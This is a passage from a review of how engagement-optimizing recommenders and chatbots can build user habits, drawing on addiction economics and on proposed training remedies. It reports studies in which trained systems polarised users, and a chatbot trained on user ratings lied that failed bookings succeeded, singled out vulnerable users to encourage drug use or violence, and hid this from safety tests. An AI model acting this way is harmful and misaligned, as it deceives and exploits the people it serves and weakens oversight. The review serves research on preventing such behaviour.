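The same remedy should also help a system discover the gains from habit, because it doesn't depend on whether the slow variable is satisfaction, which the user presumably wants to rise, or a habit the user would rather not have. A large platform can also get around slow learning in other ways, since it has far more than 14,000 users and its engineers can write the slow variable into the system by hand, as Spotify's did. Slow learning is therefore a reason to expect less habit-building from a generic algorithm, but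 only a weak reason to expect less from a system that engineers designed for long-term use.

### Trained systems that exploited users

In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a learning recommender gave up early reward for more later, as a system does when it chooses B over A. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards.

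With left-leaning users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. It then recommended mostly left-wing articles, which they clicked on more than they had before. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. It did not use this polarising strategy on the centrist user, on whom it would not have worked. The same phases appeared with users who were not in its training.

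By the researchers' definition, this system exploited its influence, even though it gained little by doing so. A simple alternative achieved similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten steps and then staying with the source that had received the most clicks. Every repeat of the training still produced the polarising policy. A small advantage may therefore be enough for a system to learn such a policy, provided training can find it.

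However, this learner had favourable conditions. The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, where it worked within a few steps, and they chose an algorithm proven to approach the best policy given enough training. Habits that take weeks to form would be much harder to exploit.

Language models can learn similar behaviour from user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Before this, the model had been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test conversations.

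Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to respond to a failed booking tool by telling users that the booking had gone through, or by talking them out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if users wanted to hear that these were fine.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with users most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving normally with everyone else. The background notes for vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. This matches the arrow from habit to action in the earlier diagram, because the chatbot treated users differently according to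 a sign of dependence. Real people may be harder to tell apart, because another language model wrote these notes specifically to suggest one type or the other.

One scenario came close to showing a system gain from building a habit. Users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It was therefore changing what users did to raise later feedback. The researchers acknowledge this set-up is unrealistic.

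The conversations lasted at most two turns, and nothing carried over from one to the next. The experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a susceptible minority, but they don't test whether the model would make people more susceptible over weeks.

The behaviour was also hard to detect and remove. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples during training improved the models' scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

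### When a longer horizon rewards quality

The Choc and Kale model also provides the main counterargument, that a system with a long horizon may treat its users better. In the simulation, a user at any given level of satisfaction engages four times as much with Choc as with Kale, so a short-sighted system always shows Choc. Satisfaction then falls until engagement averages only about 0.6 units per recommendation, compared with about 1.8 for a system that always shows Kale.

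Showing Choc about a third of the time produces more engagement than always showing Kale, about 2.8 units, because the system can use some of the satisfaction that Kale has built up. The best policy in the model shows Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc when it is high. A longer horizon thus leads the system to maintain users' satisfaction, but only as far as doing so increases engagement.

There is evidence that quality affects use slowly in practice. Mladenov and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, *Focusing on the Long-Term*, in which changes in the number and quality of ads altered, over months, how readily users clicked. They also cite work at YouTube in which more varied recommendations produced a similarly slow and lasting change in engagement. A company that ignored these effects could annoy users and lose money by showing too many bad ads.

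A could also increase later use, because people who enjoyed the documentaries might come back out of satisfaction rather than habit. If a minute of A led to at least 59 per cent as much later use as a minute of B, the system would choose A at any discount factor. Whether a longer horizon helps users therefore depends on whether satisfaction or habit brings more people back.

Habits also reach a limit. The habit-stock rule has no such limit, so B looks as attractive for someone who already uses the app three hours a day as for a new user. Under the repetition rule, each repetition adds less than the one before. B beats A in the long run only if its after-effects are at least 26 per cent of their original size. If they shrank at the rate typical of volunteers whose data fitted the model well in the study by Lally and colleagues, they would fall below this threshold after about 32 repetitions,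 or a month of nightly use.

This calculation mixes two models, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that the incentive to build a habit is strongest with new users, and that a far-sighted system might later switch to A and return to B if the habit faded. Even after a habit saturates at one cue, new habits can form at others. Someone who always opens the app in bed could still develop a separate habit of opening it on the bus.

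### Competition for attention

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows that competition can encourage habit-building, even though people can leave a service that treats them badly. In its model, platforms are free to use, earn money from attention, and choose how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less worthwhile to join, but someone who has joined gains more from each extra minute there.

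In a version of the model based on habit, past use raises the amount of use a person needs to get the same benefit, and the increase is larger on more addictive platforms. A person's long-run self decides which platforms to join, knowing what will follow, and their short-run selves decide how long to stay.

The effect of competition depends on how much attention people have to spare. In the paper's numerical example, a person who spends attention a on a platform with addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)), and each unit of attention costs 0.5. Solving the example for two limits on total attention gives these results:

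| Limit on attention | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

At the lower limit, the user spends all their available attention even on a platform that isn't addictive, so a single platform gains nothing by becoming more addictive. With two platforms, each can take time from the other, so both become somewhat addictive and the user is worse off despite having more choice.

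At the higher limit, a single platform can increase total use by becoming more addictive, and it does so until the user is barely willing to join. A second platform gives the user an alternative, which forces both to be less addictive. Competition therefore helps users when they have time to spare and harms them when their time is nearly full. The example also implies that limiting screen time could help users of a single platform, because they benefit more at a limit of 0.5 than at 1.0.

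The good effects of competition depend on people foreseeing how a platform will affect them and refusing to join if the effect is too harmful. If people join apps without giving much weight to the habits they will form, as the phone experiment suggests they might, competition will restrain platforms less than the model predicts.

Ichihashi and Kim also consider the case where making a service addictive costs money. When the cost is high enough, competing platforms make their services more addictive than would maximize their combined profits, so all of them could earn more under a shared limit on addictiveness. If platforms earned only from fees that did not depend on use, they would choose no addictiveness at all, because the third of the four conditions would no longer hold.

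A rival's behaviour can also change what is best for a single platform. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Instagram. A moderately interested user opens the app on 60 per cent of days, and a highly interested user on 90 per cent. Instagram can raise a user's interest to the higher level by giving up 6 units of revenue at the start, and it discounts revenue by 5 per cent a day. Its total payoff is 12.1 if it does this and 12.4 if it doesn't, so it leaves the user moderately interested.

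Rival apps then become more addictive. If the user skips Instagram for a day, a rival may capture their attention, and the chance that they open Instagram the next day halves. Instagram's payoff drops to 9.4 without the investment but only to 10.7 with it, so its best policy is now to make the user highly interested. It earns less than before, but the user opens the app on about 82 per cent of days instead of 60.

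The reason is that a missed day now also lowers the chance that the user opens the app the next day. Before the change, a moderately interested user opened the app with probability 0.6 whether or not they had used it the day before. After the change, the probability is still 0.6 after a day of use but only 0.3 after a missed day. This is state dependence, much as in World 2, where all users have the same habit. The more a user's return depends on having used the app the day before, the more a platform should be willing to spend to prevent a gap.

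The example's result is sensitive to the numbers chosen, because the two original payoffs were almost equal. In the wider model, the effect arises only when users are already fairly engaged. The model also holds rivals' behaviour fixed, and Calvano and colleagues leave open what would happen if several apps responded to one another.

The paper calls highly interested users "addicted", but in the model Instagram can raise interest with anything that costs it revenue now and makes people more likely to return. The paper's example is showing fewer ads. Instagram could therefore respond to an addictive rival by becoming more pleasant to use or more habit-forming, and its use would rise to 82 per cent of days in either case.

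## When habitual use departs from what people say they want

Two people can have the same habit stock and get the same score on an automaticity questionnaire while using their apps very differently. One decided in January to learn Spanish, picked breakfast as the cue, and now opens a language app every morning without thinking about it and uses it for 40 minutes. The other opens a video feed in bed, watches for 40 minutes past midnight, and regrets it the next day.

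Habit strength alone therefore doesn't show whether a habit is harmful. In the base diagram, the two people differ in how well their use satisfies their stated preferences, but this difference doesn't affect the system's objective. Measuring it requires deciding which of a person's choices and judgements should count, and economists studying addiction have long disagreed about this.

### Rational addiction

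Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, because people foresee the consequences and choose them anyway. The theory has four main premises:

1. Preferences are stable. A new user and a heavy user may get different enjoyment from an app, but only because their past use differs.
2. Past use affects well-being through the habit stock.
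3. People make a consistent plan for the rest of their lives. They discount the future at a constant rate, so when the time comes they still want to do what they planned.
4. People respond to the full price of use, which is the market price plus the money value of any later cost, or minus that of any later benefit. A free video feed has a high full price if it costs its user sleep.

In this theory, a person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more later. This requires past use to increase the appeal of present use by more than it increases the full price. Becker and Murphy apply the definition to jogging, work and religion as well as to cocaine. An addiction is harmful if past use lowers later well-being and earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. The language learner would have a beneficial addiction and the midnight viewer a harmful one, but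 both would have chosen well by their own standards. The phone experiment of Allcott and colleagues could not determine which kind of addiction people have, because the direct effect of habit on well-being cannot be measured from usage data.

The theory also explains why some people use a product heavily while others avoid it. If past use has a strong enough effect on current use, people above a certain level of use keep increasing it, while people below that level gradually stop. The effect estimated in the phone study is well below the strength needed for use to grow without limit, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to the study's average participant.

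"Rational" has a weak meaning here, since someone who ignores the future entirely still qualifies. The theory can also allow for unhappy addicts. A stressful event might have started the midnight viewing, and stopping now might feel worse than continuing.

It is less able to explain why people want to restrict their own later choices. Someone with a consistent plan has no use for a time limit, because the limit could only block things they will still want to do. Demand for the limit tool in the phone experiment is therefore good evidence against the third premise, at least for phone apps.

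### Temptation, projection bias and cue-triggered mistakes

Economists used to test the theory of rational addiction by checking whether smokers cut back before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, point out that smokers could rarely have known about the rises in time. Of 160 changes in US state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislators passed only 8 at least a year before they took effect. Gruber and Köszegi therefore looked at the months between a state passing a tax rise and the tax taking effect. They used birth records, which note how much mothers smoked, and found that smoking fell during those months.

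Smokers therefore look ahead to some extent, but people who look ahead can still break their plans. Suppose the midnight viewer values tonight's videos at 10 and the resulting tiredness at −12, and gives anything in the future 70 per cent of the weight of the present. At noon both effects are in the future, so they count as 7 and −8.4, and the viewer plans to go to sleep. At midnight the videos count as 10 and the tiredness still as −8.4, so the viewer watches.

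Gruber and Köszegi build this inconsistency into the Becker–Murphy model and find that the new version, like the original, predicts that smokers will cut back before a tax rise. Their data can't distinguish between the two versions. If smokers are consistent, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others, but if they are inconsistent, it should also cover part of the harm they do to their later selves. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that harm to later selves at about $30 a pack, or 100 times the harm to others. Even modest inconsistency would justify a tax at least a dollar higher.

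*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved more short-sightedly than others. The theory of rational addiction explains this as a difference in patience. If it partly reflects inconsistent preferences instead, these groups may have the most to gain from help limiting their use.

Projection bias is a different error, in which people choose as if habit will not change what they want later. Someone with complete projection bias would decide whether to spend ten extra minutes tonight as though doing so would not increase later use. The phone participants also gave little weight to later effects, but they had predicted them quite accurately, so their problem may have been inattention rather than false belief. Projection bias can also prevent good habits. The language learner might give up on the third morning because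 practice is hard and seems likely to stay hard.

In 2004, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that much addictive use is a mistake. In their model, a cue can put a person into a "hot" state in which they use the substance regardless of what they prefer, and past use makes cues more likely to have this effect. In a "cold" state, the same person understands the danger and may try to avoid the cues.

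In the temptation account, the midnight viewer really wants the video more at midnight than at noon. In the cue-triggered account, picking up the phone is no evidence of what the viewer wants. Under that account, payments should not influence anyone already in a hot state, yet the bonus in the phone experiment cut use substantially. Cue-triggered mistakes alone therefore can't explain all phone use, although some participants may have earned the bonus by planning ahead, such as by leaving the phone in another room.

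### Two selves who share control

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a single session as a conflict between impulse and reflection. The user sees items one after another. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content.

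The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items and the expected net value are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the user then consumes on impulse, which take time but bring no value.

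Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average. Making the content more moreish then has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the user gets less out of them, until the user abruptly quits. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement and then an unexplained departure. Abrupt quitting also occurs in Becker and Murphy's theory, so it doesn't show which account is right.

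Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If p is 0 and the platform improves its content so that q rises to 0.875, sessions again last eight items and look the same to the platform, but their value is 8 instead of 2.

Engagement can rise while value falls even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer in ten messages worth 1.3 each when it could have used five worth 2 each. The longer conversation has a net value of 3 and the shorter one 5. The paper proves that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, the most engaging content is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

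The model does not include habit, and the paper states that moreishness leaves out the effects of past use. Adding habit makes the outcome worse. In the table, a user's net value never falls below zero because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Someone who opens it automatically on getting into bed skips that decision. With p at 0.9, that person would consume 14 items a night at a net value of −4, and the platform would record its longest sessions.

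### Return visits as a sign of value

One response is to look for behaviour that reveals more about what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, argue that some actions are better evidence of value than others. Pressing "like" on an item, for example, is stronger evidence than only clicking on it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that the most plentiful signals mostly capture quick reactions, so systems trained on them learn little about what people want on reflection.

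Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using return visits. They assume that an impulsive session may bring someone back soon but has no lasting effect, while a valuable session keeps bringing them back for longer. In their model, the rate at which a user returns is

m + the sum over past visits of [A·k·e^(−kτ) + B·j·e^(−jτ)].

Here m is a constant background rate and τ is the time since a given visit. That visit directly triggers an average of A extra visits through impulse and B through value. The effect of impulse fades at rate k, and the effect of value fades at a slower rate, j. A and B depend on what the user saw, so the system can learn which content keeps people coming back for longer and recommend more of it.

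Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the effects of impulse and value if they fade at different rates and some other conditions hold. One is that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which is unlikely for a recommender that learns from each visit. In simulations, recommending by estimated value gave users the highest value possible. Recommending by a mixture of impulse and value gave them about half as much when the two were even slightly opposed.

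The simulated users followed the model exactly. The test that varied the fading rates used about a million sessions from a single user, which would take 280 years to collect at ten visits a day, though a platform could pool the records of similar users instead. Even with a million sessions, the estimates of what the user valued were very inaccurate when both effects faded at the same rate.

Habits can also affect behaviour for weeks, which is a serious problem for this method. A system that sorted causes only by how long they last would mistake habit for value. The language learner and the midnight viewer both come back every day, so both would seem satisfied, and the system would keep recommending whatever had built their habits. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

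They also cite evidence that people who get more value from a platform are more likely to keep using it. Return visits may therefore distinguish useful articles from clickbait better than clicks do, but they are a poor way to tell good habits from bad ones. Visits made without the usual cue might be more informative. If the learner still practises on holiday, when breakfast is at a different time and place, habit is a less likely explanation. Even then, the learner may want the app without liking it much, as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants did with a chatbot.

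### Choosing for a user who can leave

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) uses ratings as well as choices. Its model gives each item two scores for each user, enrichment (the value the user really wants) and temptation (immediate appeal). Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the model assumes ratings depend more on enrichment, because people usually think more carefully when they rate something. An item that someone often picks but rates poorly is therefore probably tempting.

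The model also includes whatever the user would do instead. Suppose that choices depend 25 per cent on enrichment and 75 per cent on temptation, a typical weighting in the paper's simulations. With invented scores, the options might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Funny clips | 1 | 9 | 7 |
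| Online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Sleep | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

The user takes the available option with the strongest pull. If the alternative is gambling, the user will gamble even if the platform recommends the lecture. Recommending the popular science video draws them away from gambling and gives them 6. If the alternative is sleep, the same video keeps them awake and leaves them 3 worse off, so the platform should recommend the lecture, because they will turn it down and go to sleep. Adding the clips to the list makes the outcome worse in both situations, whereas in ordinary recommender models an extra option does no harm because users can ignore it.

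Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that gives the user the most expected enrichment after accounting for their likely alternatives. In simulations, this strategy beat recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. The researchers also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but had to simulate the site's recommendations and users' choices. The results show that the method can work if the behavioural model is right, but they do not test the model on real choices.

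This method distinguishes the learner from the midnight viewer better than return visits do. The learner would presumably rate the lessons well and the midnight viewer would rate the feed badly, even though both return every day. However, the model would attribute automatic viewing to the appeal of the videos, and so would predict that duller videos would reduce it. Under the repetition rule, a strong habit could continue for some time even if the videos became duller.

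### When preferences themselves change

Using a system can change what people want, and they may come to approve of the change. The discussion so far has assumed instead that users have a fixed set of real preferences, which impulse or habit keeps them from acting on.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover people whose preferences can change. In the standard model, a single reward function scores every step. The paper's "dynamic reward" version adds a set of possible cognitive states for the person, written θ (theta), each with its own reward function. An action can change θ as well as the world, so a person may give an evening of videos a low score now but a high score once their cognitive state has changed.

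A habit belongs in θ if it makes an app more enjoyable. If it only makes someone open the app automatically, the person's judgement of the app may not change, and the habit belongs with the state of the world.

Suppose someone who doesn't yet watch videos at night rates a night with them at −2 and a night without them at 0. After seven nights of watching, they enjoy it and rate each further night at +1. The real-time objective scores each night by the preferences the person has that night. The first seven nights total −14 and each later night adds 1, so a system that maximizes the total over more than 21 nights will get the person watching despite their initial objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly use this objective.

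The initial-reward objective scores every night by the preferences the person had at the start, so in this example the system would never show the videos. But if the system first learned the person's preferences after the habit had formed, it would always show them. If the person then lost the taste for late-night videos during a holiday, the system would try to restore it.

Optimizing for initial reward can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

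The paper compares eight objectives and finds a fault in each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old wants or make the later person miserable |
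| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on θ allowed | Rules out helpful influence and often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Still rewards clickbait, and prevents useful planning |
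| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | A single objecting version can block all action |

ParetoUD permits a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. It would reject the late-night videos because the person objected at the start. It would allow the language app to build a habit if the learner approved of it both before and after. But if the learner could also turn into someone who considered Spanish a waste of time, the app would have to do nothing.

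These are small invented examples, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change, so better measurement would not remove the problem. They suggest aiming for acceptable compromises, since people often manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes are changing.

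### Advance choices, regret and paying for limits

Researchers need a way to find out what a particular user wants. One option is to rely on choices made in advance, such as by asking the midnight viewer at noon how long they would like to watch that night. This removes immediate temptation, but people choosing in advance may forget how tired they will be. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. A recommender that relied on this choice would have kept suggesting long epics. The author eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight, so the choice was perhaps sincere but suited to a different occasion.

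Another option is to ask users about regret. In the two-selves model, regretted use is the amount people consume beyond what they wanted, which is three items when p is 0.75 in the earlier example. Minimizing regret isn't always best for the user, though. Suppose content that is more moreish is also more enjoyable, so that v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user then gets the most value when p is 0.55, about 6.5 compared with 5 when there are no regretted items, even though they regret 1.2 items per session.

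A system can also reduce regret by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant soothes her worries instead, because it has learned that this satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up content with her unhealthy diet and regrets nothing, so a survey at the end would record a success, even though she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

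Researchers can also ask how much people would pay for a limit on their own use, as Allcott and colleagues did. This makes people back their stated wishes with money, but it works only if they know they have a problem. Gruber and Köszegi note that smokers look for devices to help them quit but also underestimate how hard quitting will be. Someone who believes every week that they will stop staying up late would pay nothing for a limit, however much it would help. Researchers could help identify these users by asking people to predict their use for the coming week and comparing the predictions with usage logs.

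## Training objectives and design rules that limit habit building

Suppose the midnight viewer has said clearly that ten minutes of video a night is enough. The developer could change what the model is rewarded for during training, or the viewer could set a limit and silence the phone. A court or regulator could also make the company redesign the app. These remedies act on different arrows in the diagram, and several require an estimate of the viewer's habit, which nobody can observe directly.

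### No credit for use gained through habit

Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which gives a system no credit for engagement it gains by changing a protected part of the user. To score an action, engineers calculate the engagement that would follow if the protected part developed as it would after a default action, while everything else responded to the actual action. The action can't influence the protected part in this calculation, so the system has no incentive to control that part.

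If habit is the protected part, the calculation leaves out the effect of tonight's use on tomorrow's habit. In the earlier example, action A adds 10 minutes a day and builds no habit, while action B adds 8 minutes that all join the habit stock. A system that gives the future full weight values B at 15.7 minutes and chooses it. If habit is protected and the default action builds none, B is worth only 8 minutes, so the system chooses A at any discount factor.

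The engineers need a good model of habit to do this. Tonight's use can raise tomorrow's use through habit, but also in other ways, such as by leaving the viewer halfway through a series. No experiment can give one person the habit from one history and the half-finished series from another, so Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't determine the path-specific score beyond a single step. A simulation can determine it, but only if its assumptions about the user are right.

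If the engineers wrongly attribute half of the effect of past use to loyalty earned by good service, and leave that half unprotected, B scores 10.6 and beats A again. B overtakes A once they mislabel more than about 41 per cent of the effect.

In the main test of the method, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left a variable of this kind, user loyalty, unprotected. They used the simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, loyalty grows when users click and makes them visit more often. The researchers protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair to earn loyalty through good service. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as fast as before. Loyalty and habit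 both appear in a usage log as return visits, so a company that copied this design could leave habit unprotected without noticing.

Interests still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Habit has the same problem, since recommendations still affect users' habits after engineers remove that effect from the calculation.

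The system may also exploit a habit that it had no incentive to build. In another example from the paper, an agent has the goal of reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one. But if the person has already fallen into the river, the second agent also takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. A recommender with the same flexibility could still show weaker videos to people who already have a bedtime habit.

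### Penalties and the choice of baseline

A milder approach is to keep rewarding actual engagement but penalise changes to the user's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of what a recommender showed and what people chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would change under a different recommender. They then score each chosen item by the user's current preferences, by the preferences the user started with, and by those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The recommender is trained to maximise the sum of the three scores.

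The test used simulated users who became more predictable if their preferences moved to certain places. The table gives each recommender's total score over ten steps when trained and evaluated using the simulated users' true behaviour.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
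| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system drove users towards a single set of preferences and gave them nothing of value as judged by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. The paper describes this drop as slight, though few companies would accept it willingly.

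A company can't see its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained and evaluated recommenders using only the learned model. The penalised system still did much better than the unpenalised one. But the learned model's error was largest for the unpenalised system, which most needed checking. It overestimated that system's combined score as 7.17, when the true score was 3.36.

A penalty on habit would leave the path through habit in place but lower the system's score for using it. Whether this changes the system's choice depends on the size of the penalty. If the same three scores, equally weighted, applied to the choice between A and B, A would score 10 on each, for a total of 30. B would score 15.7 for actual engagement and 8 on each of the two comparison scores, for a total of 31.7, so the system would still choose B. The comparison scores would each need about 1.4 times the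 weight of actual engagement before the system chose A.

Choosing a baseline is harder for habits than for preferences. Comparing users with how they were at the start would discourage the language learner's useful routine. It would also treat the midnight viewer's habit as normal if measurement began after that habit had formed.

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate a person with access to all content and full control over how their preferences develop. But under the repetition rule, someone who opened a feed of random videos at eleven every night would still form a bedtime habit, and this baseline would count that habit as natural. In their later work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare the user with someone whose system does nothing. This comparison attributes the whole habit to the system, including any part the user wanted. A routine the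 user chose in advance would probably be the best baseline for habit, despite the weaknesses of advance choices.

### A shorter horizon

Counting only tonight's use in the objective removes the causal arrow from tomorrow's use to the objective, and therefore the path through habit. A major advantage of this remedy is that developers don't need to know anything about the habit.

In the earlier example of a person who comes to enjoy late-night videos, changing the person's tastes raises the system's total score only after 21 nights, so a system with a shorter horizon would not do it. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back to the first. They prove that if the second set yields a higher average score, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change the person.

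A short horizon can also leave out later harms. A recommender that optimizes only the next step will always choose clickbait if it gets the most clicks now, even though users gradually lose trust in the recommendations, a loss that a longer horizon would include. A short horizon can also build habits unintentionally. If B added 11 minutes tonight instead of 8, a short-horizon system would choose it over A, and the user would acquire the habit.

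The one-step recommender in the table pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon system, though less far, and it served their initial preferences much worse than the penalised system did. In that simulation, at least, a penalty protected users better than a short horizon. Developers also have to decide how long a step is. A horizon of one evening still rewards a system for making each video increase the user's urge to watch the next. A company can also reintroduce the long horizon by keeping whichever version performs best in a test lasting several months.

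### Breaks that bring people back

Some apps suggest that users take a break, which weakens the effect of the system's action on that night's use. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) design a system that learns when to suggest one. Their model tracks a hidden variable for the user's interest, which falls as the user consumes recommendations and recovers with rest. Good recommendations raise the rate of visits while interest is high, but visits fall sharply once interest runs out.

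Write k for the pull of the recommendations and a for how quickly visits would decline without them. The system should then respond to a share p of visits with a break instead of an item, where

p = 1 − 2a/k,

or never suggest a break if this is negative. If k is four times a, half of all visits should end in a break. In the model's long-run equilibrium, the user's interest doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and visits rise by a third.

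The system estimates these quantities for each user by first trying a few break rates on small groups. Saig and Rosenfeld tested it on simulated users built from a million real film ratings. Engagement was 5.98 per cent higher than without breaks, and within about 0.8 per cent of that achieved by a policy with full knowledge of the users. The simulated users behaved much as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

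Whether the break helps the user depends on what the user wants. The formula maximises visits, including those that end in a break. In the example above, visits rise by a third but items consumed fall by a third. That would help someone who wants to watch fewer videos, but not someone who wants to stop reaching for the phone, and under the repetition rule the extra visits could strengthen the habit of opening the app.

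The policy also never offers a break to anyone for whom k is less than twice a, even if that person has asked to use the app less. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that sustained engagement and well-being are closely connected, but their objective contains only engagement. A system designed for the user would sometimes suggest a break even when the break was predicted to reduce later visits.

The paper by Bolis and colleagues on "addiction-aware" recommenders discusses how a recommender might predict and prevent overuse, but its published simulations include only a recommender that causes it. That recommender chooses among four kinds of content and learns which ones users accept, giving more weight to recent responses. Across 900 simulations for each setting, it learned what users found rewarding and could push them towards addictive use. The results were worse when the researchers altered the internal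 model of simulated users who plan ahead, so that the healthy state seemed impossible to reach. This suggests that people who can't picture life with less use may be easier to exploit.

### Limits and cues

When users set their own limits, the system doesn't need to estimate their habits, because the users decide how much use is too much. The limits weaken the effect of both habit and temptation on use. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, limits reduced use by 16 per cent on average, though the effect shrank over time.

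A limit that takes one tap to dismiss is much weaker, because the person deciding whether to dismiss it is facing the temptation it was meant to control. The European Commission considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss or overlook, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission* report.

Turning off notifications removes the causal arrow from the system's action to the cue, but this works only if the notification is the cue. Someone who opens a feed when plugging in the phone beside the bed will still meet that cue every night. A designer therefore needs to know which cue triggers each user's habit. Under the repetition rule, even a habit triggered by notifications may survive a period without them.

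Autoplay affects what happens after the app is open. Without it, the viewer has to choose each video, which gives the reflective self more chances to stop. In the two-selves model, lowering the chance of continuing on impulse from 0.75 to 0.5 shortens a session from eight items to six and doubles its value to the user. Removing autoplay could still leave the bedtime habit of opening the app just as strong.

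### Developers' rules for chatbots

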